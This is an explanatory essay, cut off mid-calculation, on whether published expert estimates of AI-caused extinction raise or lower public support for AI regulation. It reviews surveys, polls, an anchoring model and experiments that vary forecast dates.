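# Do stated probabilities of AI catastrophe change support for AI regulation? The experimental evidence

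## The figures in dispute and what an experiment on them measures

A person's estimate of the chance that advanced AI will cause human extinction, or a catastrophe on a similar scale, is informally called their p(doom). These estimates range from about 0.1% to more than 50%. AI researchers, professional forecasters and employees of AI companies have all published theirs, and the figures now appear in headlines and in arguments over how strictly governments should regulate AI. Some people worry that readers who hear that experts put the risk at 5%, or at 0.1%, might conclude that nobody needs to do much about it. Experiments can test whether readers react that way, but the answer depends a good deal on what the low figure is compared with.

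### The published figures

The most quoted numbers come from a survey series that AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run since 2016. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked 1,321 of them how likely it was that future progress in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly lasting and serious loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Either number is a fair summary, but the mean makes the risk sound about three times as large.

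The wording of the question also changed the answers. Another 661 respondents were asked how likely it was that human *inability to control* future AI would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10% (mean 19.4%). This is odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it should have received a lower probability. A further 655 people saw a version that added "within the next 100 years", and their median answer was 5% (mean 14.4%). Grace and colleagues take such framing effects as a reason for caution about all the figures. They cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked.

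The next round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, collected answers in December 2024 and came out in September 2026. On the general wording, the median had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across all three wordings, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. According to *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, by the writer Hanania, a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or less. Only about a tenth of those invited replied. The survey team also thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which it drew its sample.

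The widest gap appears in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, for which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them "superforecasters" with strong records in forecasting. The participants argued for eight weeks in 2023. The median worried participant started at a 25% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and ended at 20%, while the median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The final medians still differed by a factor of more than 150. The organisers chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so the gap doesn't represent expert opinion at large.

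Other recent figures concern different events, which is easy to miss when someone quotes the number alone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, a lower threshold than extinction. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. A journalist could quote either figure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a still looser definition, which counts a financial loss above $100 billion as catastrophic. Its 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if business goes on as usual.

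Some current and former employees of AI labs have given their own estimates. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and his former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists other estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave a figure of about 50%, with no time span. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

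These qualifications tend not to reach readers. The summary above the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributes Hubinger's estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and places the danger "this decade", but the article itself attributes the estimate to him alone and gives a ten-year span. The Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that Hubinger was speaking for himself and not for the company. He also called the risk from today's models low. People who ask a chatbot instead of reading the news may well get a figure near 10% too. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the 2023 survey question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%.

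An experiment has to fix one *stated probability*, the number that appears in a message or that an expert gives, and specify the event it refers to and the date by which that event would occur. The probability the reader comes to believe is a separate quantity.

### The demobilisation claim, step by step

Demobilisation here means a fall in policy support or political action that a message causes, measured against a named comparison group. Policy support means agreement with a specific measure, such as a new regulator or a pause in development. The fear that low figures demobilise people rests on five premises:

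1. People notice the figure.
2. They believe it, at least enough to move their own estimate towards it.
3. The lower estimate makes them less concerned.
4. Being less concerned, they want less regulation.
5. Wanting less regulation, they act less: fewer letters to legislators, fewer signatures, fewer donations.

It is not a silly story. When the 2023 survey came out, IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) greeted the 5% figure with "Phew". But the writer's next question was whether 5% is good or bad, and many readers are probably stuck at that point, since few people have a feel for what a tolerable chance of extinction would be. (The article also called 5% the "average" estimate. It was the median, and the average was three times as high.)

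Showing people a probability may change the number they report without changing what they believe. A person who has just read "5%" may write down a number near 5% because of anchoring, the tendency to give an estimate close to a number one has just seen. People with settled views may not change their answers at all. The participants in the adversarial collaboration spent dozens of hours on one another's arguments and barely converged.

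People who give a low estimate may still be concerned. Rosenberg and colleagues report that many of the sceptics in that project considered their own forecasts worryingly high, even though their median was close to one in a thousand. This is a reasonable reaction to something as bad as extinction.

Greater concern about AI may not lead to much more support for regulation. Between the 2023 and 2024 rounds of the AI Impacts survey, the median extinction estimate doubled, yet the share of researchers who would feel most optimistic about humanity's future with slower AI progress stayed at about 34%. Within that group, the share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. Comparing two survey rounds is not an experiment, and preferring slower progress is not the same as supporting a law. Still, if policy views closely followed the probability, one would expect a larger change after the estimate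 doubled.

What seem to be reader comments under Hanania's essay also raise a logical objection. Some forecasters may give low numbers because they expect governments to step in, in which case it is a mistake to cite those numbers as a reason not to regulate. Williams's 70%, conditional on no regulation, shows how much such an assumption could matter. Another comment holds that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction justify much the same policies. Both points seem largely right about what readers should conclude, but the demobilisation claim is about what they actually conclude, and people often draw bad inferences.

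Even if every premise is partly true, the effect may be small by the end of the chain. Suppose that half of readers notice the figure, half of those revise their estimate, half of those become less concerned, half of those withdraw support for a regulator, and half of those then skip something they would otherwise have done. With these invented fractions, about 6% of readers would change their policy view and 3% would change their behaviour. A large change in belief can therefore lead to only a small change in politics, and a study that measures only belief cannot show how much policy views or behaviour change.

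A high figure could also lower support by convincing people that nothing will help. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports some critics' view that preoccupation with speculative catastrophe draws attention away from regulating harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy.

### What random assignment does

A poll might find that people with a low p(doom) also tend to oppose AI regulation. That would be weak evidence that the figures themselves change support for regulation. People who already dislike regulation may seek out reassuring numbers, or people who work in technology may tend to hold both views.

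An experiment gets around this by having a computer assign participants to groups at random. The *treatment* group reads the message under test, the *control* group does not, and then everyone answers the same questions. If the groups are large enough, random assignment should make them alike on average in age, politics, trust in experts and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If support for a regulator is then 69% in the treatment group and 66% in the control group, the estimated average effect of the message is 3 percentage points. Researchers can also show different probabilities, such as 1%, 10% and 50%, to separate treatment groups and trace the dose-response, which is how support changes as the stated probability rises.

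Surveying a single audience twice is a weaker design. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who chose to attend an event at Harvard University. Before the event, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Without a comparable group that did not attend, the study cannot separate the effect of the event from the effect of answering the same question twice. An audience this worried is also a poor guide to how other people would respond.

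An average effect can also hide opposing changes in opinion. If a message makes a third of people more supportive of regulation and another third less supportive by the same amount, the average effect is zero, even though most people's views changed.

### Three comparisons that people confuse

The claim that low figures reduce support for regulation can mean at least three things. In a hypothetical experiment with three randomly assigned groups, support for an AI regulator is 72% among people who read that the risk of AI catastrophe is 40%, 69% among people who read that it is 5%, and 66% among people who read no figure.

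Stating a 5% probability of AI catastrophe produces 3 points less support for regulation than stating a 40% probability. This comparison is the relevant one for an editor who has room for one expert and must choose between a sceptic and a worried researcher.

The same 5% figure produces 3 points more support than giving no figure. This is the relevant comparison for a research group that wonders whether publishing its low estimate will reduce support for regulation, and here it does not. A headline saying that low risk estimates weaken support for AI rules would be accurate about the first comparison but wrong about this one.

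A figure can be low relative to the reader's prior belief, which is the probability they held before seeing the message. For most of the Harvard audience, 5% would have been very good news, but it might shock someone who had never taken the idea seriously. Suppose that half of the participants in the invented experiment came in believing 30% and the other half 1%. With no figure, support is 80% in the worried half and 52% in the unworried half, which averages to 66%. After reading "5%", support is 77% in the worried half and 61% in the unworried half, which averages to 69%. The low figure reduced support among people who were already worried, who may be the most likely to write to a legislator, but the overall average doesn't show this because it rose.

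To make that last comparison, researchers must ask all participants, including the control group, for their own estimates before showing them anything. But a participant who has just written down "30%" may read the message differently from one who was never asked for an estimate. Researchers also don't assign prior beliefs at random, so the worried and unworried halves will differ in other ways. The experiment shows the figure's effect within each half, but it does not prove that prior beliefs caused the halves to react differently.

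A control group that gets no figure might read nothing about AI catastrophe, or it might read a text that mentions the danger without giving a probability. If it reads nothing, the 3-point rise from the low figure combines the effect of the number with the effect of mentioning extinction. Isolating the effect of the number requires the second kind of control. In either case, after the headlines of September 2026, a fair number of control participants will have seen "10%" elsewhere.

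### What the available studies vary

The studies that bear on the demobilisation claim change different things in the message, and they differ in how directly they test it.

Experiments that vary a stated probability of catastrophe come closest to testing the claim that such figures change support for AI regulation. Researchers show people a figure and record any change in their beliefs or attitudes. Such a study fully tests the claim only if it includes both a low and a high figure and measures policy support.

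Other experiments vary a **date**, telling people that experts expect advanced AI either soon or further in the future. A date is also an expert forecast, and an early one might create the same urgency as a high probability, but it doesn't indicate how likely a catastrophe is. Real statements often combine the two. Hubinger's estimate, for example, contains both a probability and a ten-year deadline, and a reader could respond to either.

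A study may instead vary an **argument**, giving people a reason to think that advanced AI is or is not dangerous. If support then changes, the reason may have caused the change, and a stated probability alone might have had no effect.

Experiments that vary the tone of a message about AI, making it more alarming or more hopeful, can show whether fear or hope increases support for regulation. They bear on the later premises, which link concern to policy and action, but provide little evidence on whether a low stated probability of catastrophe reassures people.

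## Experiments that show people a probability of AI catastrophe

It is hard to find an experiment that varies the stated probability of AI catastrophe and then measures support for regulation. One may well exist, since campaign groups often keep their message tests private and trial registries list many studies that have no results yet. The closest published work seems to be a set of 2024 polls in which some people read that experts put the risk at around 5%. The pollsters asked people for their own estimates before and after but didn't ask about policy.

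Experiments that do ask about policy tend to vary something other than the stated probability of catastrophe. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents first rate how far AI is a risk rather than an opportunity and how strongly they agree that it requires regulation. They then judge regulatory options whose features vary at random from one respondent to the next. This design can show what kind of regulation people want, but not whether reading that the probability of catastrophe is 5% would reduce their support for regulation.

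Two registered trials come closer in design. In *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, Betai and Chen (2025) plan to randomly assign people to a control group or to one of six groups that receive short pieces of information about generative AI, then measure outcomes that include support for national and global AI governance. The trial would test the effect of a stated probability of catastrophe if one group received such a figure, but its stated aims centre on AI adoption, skills and "socioeconomic, ethical, and geopolitical concerns". In *Climate Doom and Policy Support*, Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren (2025) describe an information experiment on how a representative US sample sees society's long-run prospects and interprets scientific projections. The experiment is about climate, and the registry lists an end date of January 2027.

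### The AI Impacts polls

Katja Grace and Nathan Young wrote up ten arguments that AI might wipe out humanity or leave it powerless, then polled people to see whether the arguments they found weak would seem weak to others too. The results confused them, so they repeated the poll, running four rounds in total. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Grace describes it as a "small and scrappy poll" without careful analysis or error checking.

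The pollsters recruited about 570 Americans, 500 of them for the main round, through Positly, an online platform for finding survey participants. Each person first said how likely it was that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven texts, said what they thought of it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their probability again. Ten of the texts were the arguments being tested. The eleventh was a control, which had the same introduction about AI threatening humanity but then argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

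People's initial estimates were high, with a mean of 24% and a median of 11%. In the main round, 65% gave the same estimate after reading, 20% raised theirs and 15% lowered theirs. If all 500 people are counted, about 100 raised their estimate and 75 lowered it, a difference that chance alone would produce roughly one time in fifteen. The mean estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points across the real arguments.

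An earlier version of the poll had the opposite result. It listed counterarguments under each argument, and of the 40 people who saw these, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. A split that uneven is unlikely to be due to chance. After Grace and Young dropped the counterarguments, the estimates began to drift upward. The pollsters didn't assign people at random to see counterarguments or not, so this only suggests that the counterarguments made the difference. It may still matter for news coverage, because stories that quote a worried expert usually quote a sceptic as well.

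The argument from expert opinion was the least effective of the eleven texts at raising people's estimates, behind even the one about music. Grace found this interesting because people constantly use that argument in public to justify worrying about extinction.

That argument was short. The version in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, last edited on 15 August 2024, has two steps. The first is that AI researchers, forecasters and a few other groups are best placed to judge the risk. The second is that the median members of these groups "frequently put substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on extinction or similar disempowerment. Two days before that edit, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) had given the example as "0.4% to 5%". A commenter on the poll results quotes the 5% version, so respondents probably read that one.

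The polls therefore state a probability but don't vary it, so no respondent read, for example, that experts put the risk at 50%. They only allow a comparison between one argument that contains a low figure and nine that contain none, and those nine also differ from it in the rest of their content.

### One figure, different readers

The commenter on the AI Impacts blog suggested a reason why an argument that AI is dangerous would make people less worried. The commenter guessed that people first give a higher number than they really believe, then read "5%" and move towards it. The commenter doubted the first number because the world would look quite different if the typical person expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction.

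A simple model makes the second half of this guess precise. Suppose a reader's new estimate is a weighted average of the old one and the figure in the text:

new belief = (1 − w) × prior belief + w × stated probability

The weight *w* is 0 if the reader ignores the figure and 1 if they adopt it completely. If *w* = 0.2, a stated probability of 5% lowers the estimate of someone who started at 24%, the mean in the polls, to 0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 5 = 20.2%. It raises the estimate of someone who started at 1% to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8%, nearly double.

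Here is what the model predicts for some of the figures in public circulation, with *w* still at 0.2:

| Prior belief | After reading 0.1% | After reading 5% | After reading 10% | After reading 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.8% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| 11% | 8.8% | 9.8% | 10.8% | 18.8% |
| 24% | 19.2% | 20.2% | 21.2% | 29.2% |
| 50% | 40.0% | 41.0% | 42.0% | 50.0% |

People who read 5% end up 9 points below people who read 50%, whatever they believed beforehand. Compared with giving no figure, stating one changes the average belief by *w* times the gap between that figure and the mean prior belief. For the poll sample, stating 5% changes it by 0.2 × (5 − 24), a fall of 3.8 points.

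That average can be misleading. When prior estimates have a mean of 24% and a median of 11%, a stated probability of 15% would raise the estimates of at least half the sample but lower the average by 1.8 points, because people with very high priors would lower their estimates by more than the others raised theirs.

The table also shows estimates only one point apart for readers shown 0.1% and 5%, because it assumes that people average percentages. They might instead treat the step from 0.1% to 1% as about as large as the step from 1% to 10%. A standard way to model this is to average the logarithms of the odds, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. With the same weight, a reader who starts at 24% then falls to about 18% after reading 5%, but to about 9% after reading 0.1%. In this model, a sceptical forecaster's figure is far more reassuring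 than the median AI researcher's, but we can't tell from the polls which model is closer to how people think.

There is also no reason to expect everyone to have the same *w*. Most people in the polls didn't change their answer. An average weight of 0.2 could mean that everyone moves a fifth of the way to the stated number, or that a fifth of people adopt it and the rest ignore it. The average would be the same in both cases, but the difference would matter to a campaigner.

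People who have already thought hard about the question seem to have a weight (*w*) close to zero. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists and superforecasters discuss threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. Neither group materially changed the other's views. In the Harvard study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 60% of attendees who knew little about the topic raised their estimates, compared with 22% of those who had read a great deal and none of the ten self-described experts. This fits the idea that newcomers are easier to persuade, though it doesn't measure *w* because the attendees heard arguments rather than just a figure.

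The model doesn't explain why people change their answers. They may have learned something, since they can reasonably assume that AI researchers know more about AI than they do. Or they may be anchoring on the number. In the classic demonstration of anchoring, from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. The wheel's number was unrelated to the question, so trust in the source can't explain the difference.

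The two explanations have different political consequences, because someone who has learned that the risk is lower than they thought might worry less and care less about regulation, while someone who has merely written down a smaller number probably won't. The polls asked for the second estimate within the same short survey, when an anchor would be fresh, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations. A better design would show another group an irrelevant 5%, such as the chance of rain tomorrow, or ask everyone again a week later. It could also ask people to say in words how AI compares with nuclear war or pandemics, so that they have no number to copy.

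### Other explanations for the poll result

Chance could explain the apparent fall after one of the eleven texts. Dividing 500 people among them leaves about 45 for each. Suppose all eleven had the same effect, on average moving 20% of readers up and 15% down. The text with the lowest result would still typically have about four more readers moving down than up.

The smallest detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a study would usually find, given its size and how much individual answers vary. As a rough guess, suppose that the third or so of people who moved shifted by about 25 points each, up or down. Comparing two groups of 45 would then usually reveal a difference of 9 points or more. The averaging model with *w* = 0.2 predicts a fall of 3.8 points, which would take around 245 people per group to detect. So the polls are too small to confirm that people moved towards the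 5%. If the expert argument had ranked in the middle, they would also have been too small to rule out such a move.

Regression to the mean may also play a part. When people answer the same question twice, those who gave an extreme answer the first time tend to give a less extreme one the second time, because carelessness or luck made the first answer more extreme. A person who dragged a slider to 90% without much thought may settle on 60% after a minute of reading about anything. This should affect all the texts about equally, so it doesn't explain why expert opinion did worst, unless the people who read that text happened to give higher first answers than the others.

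Regression to the mean can look like the averaging model, because high estimates fall and low ones rise in both cases. If worried people lowered their estimates after reading "5%", that would be weak evidence for the averaging model unless they lowered them by more than equally worried people who read something else.

The music text is the natural comparison, but it is a strange control. It ranked third from last at raising people's estimates but third from the top for how compelling people found it. Grace took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell a real argument from noise. A reading more charitable to the public is that the text argues quite well for something other than the danger of AI, and people may have rated it on that basis. The text is also a problematic baseline because someone who is promised a reason to fear AI and then gets a paragraph about music might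 well conclude that the case for fear is weak.

People may not trust the experts. When a reader of the LessWrong copy of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* wondered why expert opinion was the least compelling argument there as well, another replied that AI experts have a terrible record on this subject and that their forecasts shift by decades with slight changes in wording. Distrust could explain why the argument failed to raise anyone's estimate, but it is a weaker explanation for a fall, because a reader who ignores the experts should not change their estimate.

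Another possible explanation is the wording. The text describes 5% as "substantial", so readers can infer what counts as a high number in this debate, and someone who had casually written 30% might decide that they had misjudged the scale. One reader of the AI Impacts list took an argument meant to raise concern as a modest claim, remarking that an argument mentioning a 5% risk clearly isn't trying to show that extinction is likely.

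Grace and Young put the raw answers online, which makes a sharper test possible. If people move towards the stated figure, those who began below 5% should have raised their estimates after reading the expert argument, and by more than people who began equally low and read one of the other texts. Neither distrust nor the shock of the word "substantial" would predict that pattern. Probably fewer than half of the 45 or so readers started that low, so the result would be uncertain. It would also depend on which version they read. Readers at 1% who saw "0.4% to 5%" might be drawn towards the bottom of the range, in which case the model predicts a slight fall, to 0.9%.

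### How the answer format changes the estimate

The pollsters asked some people to type their probability into a box, others to move a slider and others to press a button for a range. People who had buttons gave substantially lower estimates before they had read any argument. Young's explanation, which Grace accepts, is that buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made small answers feel more acceptable. The buttons therefore had some of the same effect as a stated probability, even on people in the control group.

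Respondents' answers moved more in both directions when they used sliders, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same spot twice. Some of the "changes of mind" in the polls must come from this imprecision.

Buttons have the opposite fault, because they can hide changes in a reader's estimate. One button covered everything from 5% to 25%, so the reader in the model who falls from 24% to 20.2% would press it both times. The reader who rises from 1% to 1.8% would also stay within one range, and a researcher would record that the figure had no effect on either reader. The coding adds another distortion, because Grace calculated average changes by treating each range as roughly its geometric mean. For 5–25% that is about 11%, which is also the median estimate reported for the whole sample, so the median may partly reflect the button ranges.

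The labels and starting positions on answer scales can also influence responses. The Harvard survey offered seven ranges and labelled the lowest, under 5%, as "very unlikely or impossible". Anyone who had just learned that experts say 3% would see that figure described this way. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) used a slider for the chance of extinction "in the next decade or two" and set it to 0% at the start. People who don't move the slider are recorded as seeing no risk, and people who do move it may give a lower estimate than they otherwise would.

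An experiment that gives every group the same format can still compare them, because the distortion applies to all of them, but combining a prior from one study with a treatment effect from another is unsafe. Poll numbers also go out of date. These polls are from 2024, and by September 2026 Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that people outside the AI labs increasingly hear the warnings as a safety alarm. It compared them to a Boeing safety chief announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. People who have absorbed that comparison may find 5% reassuring where the public of 2024 did not, or they may now consider any such number intolerable.

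### From a changed estimate to policy support

A few other studies measured beliefs about extinction before and after people saw a message, and some also asked about regulation. Alexia Georgiadis's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, an Existential Risk Observatory study, showed news articles or videos to 500 American and Dutch participants. Their mean estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, a much larger change than in the AI Impacts polls. The study compared different articles and videos rather than different probabilities, and it had no control group because every participant saw one. It also found widespread support for government regulation among people whose awareness of the risk had increased, but they may have supported regulation beforehand.

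The pilot study in *Effective AI Outreach* asked about policy more directly. After spending an average of three minutes with educational material on catastrophic AI risk, 79% of people reported being more concerned and 80% more supportive of federal AI regulation. The share who said "much more" was 21% for concern and 32% for regulation. This is odd if concern drives policy views, since one would then expect a smaller effect on support for regulation than on concern. A likely reason is that people who have just read warnings about AI, and are then asked whether they now support regulation more, can tell which answer would please the person asking.

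Detecting an effect on policy support also takes a much larger sample than detecting an effect on people's estimates. To reliably detect a 3-point difference in support for a regulator, like the one in the hypothetical experiment earlier, researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group, more than eighty times as many as read each text in the AI Impacts polls.

Climate researchers have run experiments on that scale using consensus messages, which state how many experts agree on a claim, for example that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. According to the gateway belief model, the theory behind these messages, people who learn of the agreement become more convinced themselves, then more worried, and then more supportive of action, whereas the demobilisation chain ends in less support.

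Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues tested messages about the scientific consensus on climate change on 10,527 people in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024). The standard message made people's estimates of scientific agreement more accurate by 0.47 standard deviations, enough to put about 68% of the treatment group on the better-informed side of the control group's average. Their own beliefs about climate change moved by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 53% on the same comparison. Worry barely changed, and support for public action did not directly increase. A second version, which added that scientists agree climate change is a crisis, did no better.

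Earlier experiments in the United States had found some increase in support for action, but the 27-country result suggests that changing people's estimates doesn't necessarily change their support for policy. Participants readily accepted what they were told about what scientists think, but their own beliefs changed much less. The AI Impacts polls asked for people's own probability but not for their guess at what experts believe, so a small change could mean that respondents missed the figure, or that they took it in and disagreed.

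*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments, whose plans the researchers fixed in advance. In both, messages about scientific consensus increased support for socially beneficial AI. Expert agreement can therefore shift attitudes to AI, at least when the message is positive. But supporting beneficial AI does not imply opposing its regulation, and many people presumably want both.

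The 97% in the climate message is the share of scientists who agree, so a higher number always makes the claim sound more certain. The 5% in the AI message is the median probability that experts assign to extinction, and it can push a reader either way. A hurried reader could also mistake the field's median view for a fringe opinion, by taking the figure to mean that 5% of experts expect extinction while the other 95% think everything will be fine.

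Researchers could avoid this by turning the probabilities into a consensus message. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median was 10% on the general wording of the question, and roughly three quarters of all respondents gave more than 1%. "Three in four AI researchers see more than a 1% chance" is much closer to the climate message than "the typical AI researcher says 10%". An experiment could show each sentence to a separate group and ask both groups what they think experts believe, what they believe themselves and whether they want a regulator.

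## Experiments that vary when experts expect advanced AI

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment in which groups read different expert forecasts about AI and then said which policies they supported. The forecasts differed in the year when people would lose their jobs to AI, not in the probability of a catastrophe. Unlike the AI Impacts polls, the study measured policy support. It found no difference between the groups that could be distinguished from chance, but the sample was too small to detect a difference of a few percentage points.

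### Three dates for the loss of jobs

Menon and Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. According to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), they randomly assigned each person to a control group or to one of three texts, which dated job loss from "transformative AI" to 2026, 2030 or 2060. The term usually means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. In each text, according to *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a news story from Menon's university, UC Merced, experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses.

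Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's. They said how confident they were and how much they worried about losing work. They also gave their views on policies including job retraining, a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), limits on automation and more funding for AI research.

According to the abstract, shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss, and did not increase support for retraining, a basic income or limits on automation. When Menon and Zhang combined the three treatment groups, those respondents were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were no different.

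The news story reports that shorter timelines made people "slightly more anxious", but also that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. Both can be true if the 2026 and 2030 groups were a little more worried than the control group, but by an amount that chance could explain. Either way, worry didn't rise steadily as the date came closer.

Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. That is possible, but it sits awkwardly with *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), a US survey in which the median forecast for artificial general intelligence was only two years away. To someone who already expects that, 2026 is perfectly credible and simply isn't news. (Expecting general intelligence soon isn't the same as expecting mass unemployment soon, so the two explanations don't exclude each other.)

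The 2060 result may also differ less from the 2026 result than it appears to. Suppose the 2060 text raised worry by 0.12 standard deviations and the 2026 text by 0.10. With about 600 people in each group, the first effect would be statistically significant and the second would not, even though they are nearly the same. To show that the 2060 text raised worry more than the 2026 text did, researchers have to compare those two groups directly.

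The 2060 group is the most interesting for the demobilisation claim. Its members read a forecast that left decades to prepare, while the control group saw no date. The 2060 group was more worried than the control group, whereas it should have been less worried if distant forecasts lulled people. This resembles the hypothetical case in which people told of a 5% risk support regulation more than people given no figure.

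The treatment groups may have worried more than the control group because they read about software engineers and nurses losing their jobs, and the predicted date may have had little effect. UC Merced says only that the control group received no timeline information, so it is unclear whether that group also read about the job losses.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how people respond once they believe an early date, because most participants apparently didn't come to believe it. According to the news story, participants who read about AI's rapid progress expected automation somewhat sooner, but the forecasts did not meaningfully change when they expected job losses. Most of the effect therefore seems to have been lost at the second step of the chain, between noticing a figure and adopting it. People who did come to expect mass unemployment within two years might well want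 different policies.

### How a date resembles a probability

The design is close to what a test of stated probabilities would need. The treatment groups get the same message except for one number from the experts, so a difference between those groups must come from the number or from what people infer from it.

Construal level theory, a psychological theory that Menon and Zhang drew on, also treats dates and probabilities alike. According to the summary in *Psychological Distance and Mental Abstraction*, people think more abstractly about things that seem less probable, are far away in time or space, or happen to others. On this view, "in 2060" and "a 0.1% chance" affect readers similarly because both make the danger feel remote.

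The evidence is less clear on whether remoteness weakens support for action. In *Climate Change From a Distance*, Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues (2019) note that earlier work had linked psychological distance to climate action. They added two surveys of just over 200 Australians each and an experiment with 319 people. Surveys can show that people who feel closer to a danger do more about it, but those people may feel closer because they already care. Menon and Zhang say their own null result fits a larger literature in which making a risk seem closer doesn't necessarily increase support for policies against it.

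One can even convert a date into a probability. Suppose that a forecast of "2060", made in 2024, means an even chance that transformative AI arrives by then, with the same chance of arrival every year. The chance that it arrives within ten years is then

1 − 0.5^(10/36) ≈ 18%

The same calculation gives 69% for a forecast of 2030 and 97% for 2026. On this reading, the experiment varied the ten-year probability of transformative AI from 18% to 97%. But few participants will have done a calculation like this, and the texts apparently gave a year without a range around it.

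The main difference is that all three texts implied that advanced AI was coming and differed only in when, whereas an expert who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% thinks it will probably never happen. A reader can dismiss a 5% risk as unlikely, but a reader told to expect advanced AI in 2060 can only put off thinking about it.

Unlike probabilities, dates also affect how much time there is to act. Someone told that AI will take their job in 2026 may decide a retraining scheme would arrive too late, while someone given a date of 2060 may think a scheme started now could work. The early date makes the problem seem more urgent but the policy less useful, and these two reactions could cancel out. If they did, we could learn little from a null result for dates about whether probabilities affect support.

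Readers may also infer other things from a date, for instance that an expert who says 2026 works for an AI company and wants to sell its products. Survey researchers say such a design lacks information equivalence, because changing one detail also changes what people assume about the others. Zhang's *Research* page lists a 2018 paper on this problem that she wrote with Allan Dafoe and Devin Caughey. Experiments that vary stated probabilities have the same weakness, since a reader may assume that "50%" comes from an activist and "0.1%" from an industry lobbyist.

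Forecasts of job loss may also sway people less than forecasts of catastrophe. People know their own work and may have firm views about whether a machine could do it, while their views on human extinction are probably less settled. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Trend across time* found that Americans do not think labour market disruptions will increase with time. If people expect about as much disruption in the near future as in the distant future, changing the date in a forecast gives them little reason to change their minds about policy.

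The policies also differ from AI regulation. Retraining and a basic income help people after AI has affected their jobs, and someone could want both while opposing any restriction on AI companies. Limiting automation is closer to regulation and is the most relevant outcome here. But it would mainly restrict employers that use AI, whereas a licensing rule for developers or a pause in development would restrict the companies that build it.

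### What about 610 people per group can show

If the computer was equally likely to assign each participant to any of the four groups, each group had about 610 people. Group size determines how large an effect had to be for the study to usually detect it.

Suppose that researchers compare the share of people who support a policy in two groups of equal size. The number of people needed in each group is

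n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true levels of support in the two groups. The value of z₁ depends on how much risk the researchers accept of reporting a difference when there is none. It is 1.96 for the usual 5% level. The value of z₂ depends on the study's *power*, the chance that it finds a difference of this size if there is one. It is 0.84 for the usual 80%.

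To detect a fall in support from 70% to 67%, the calculation is

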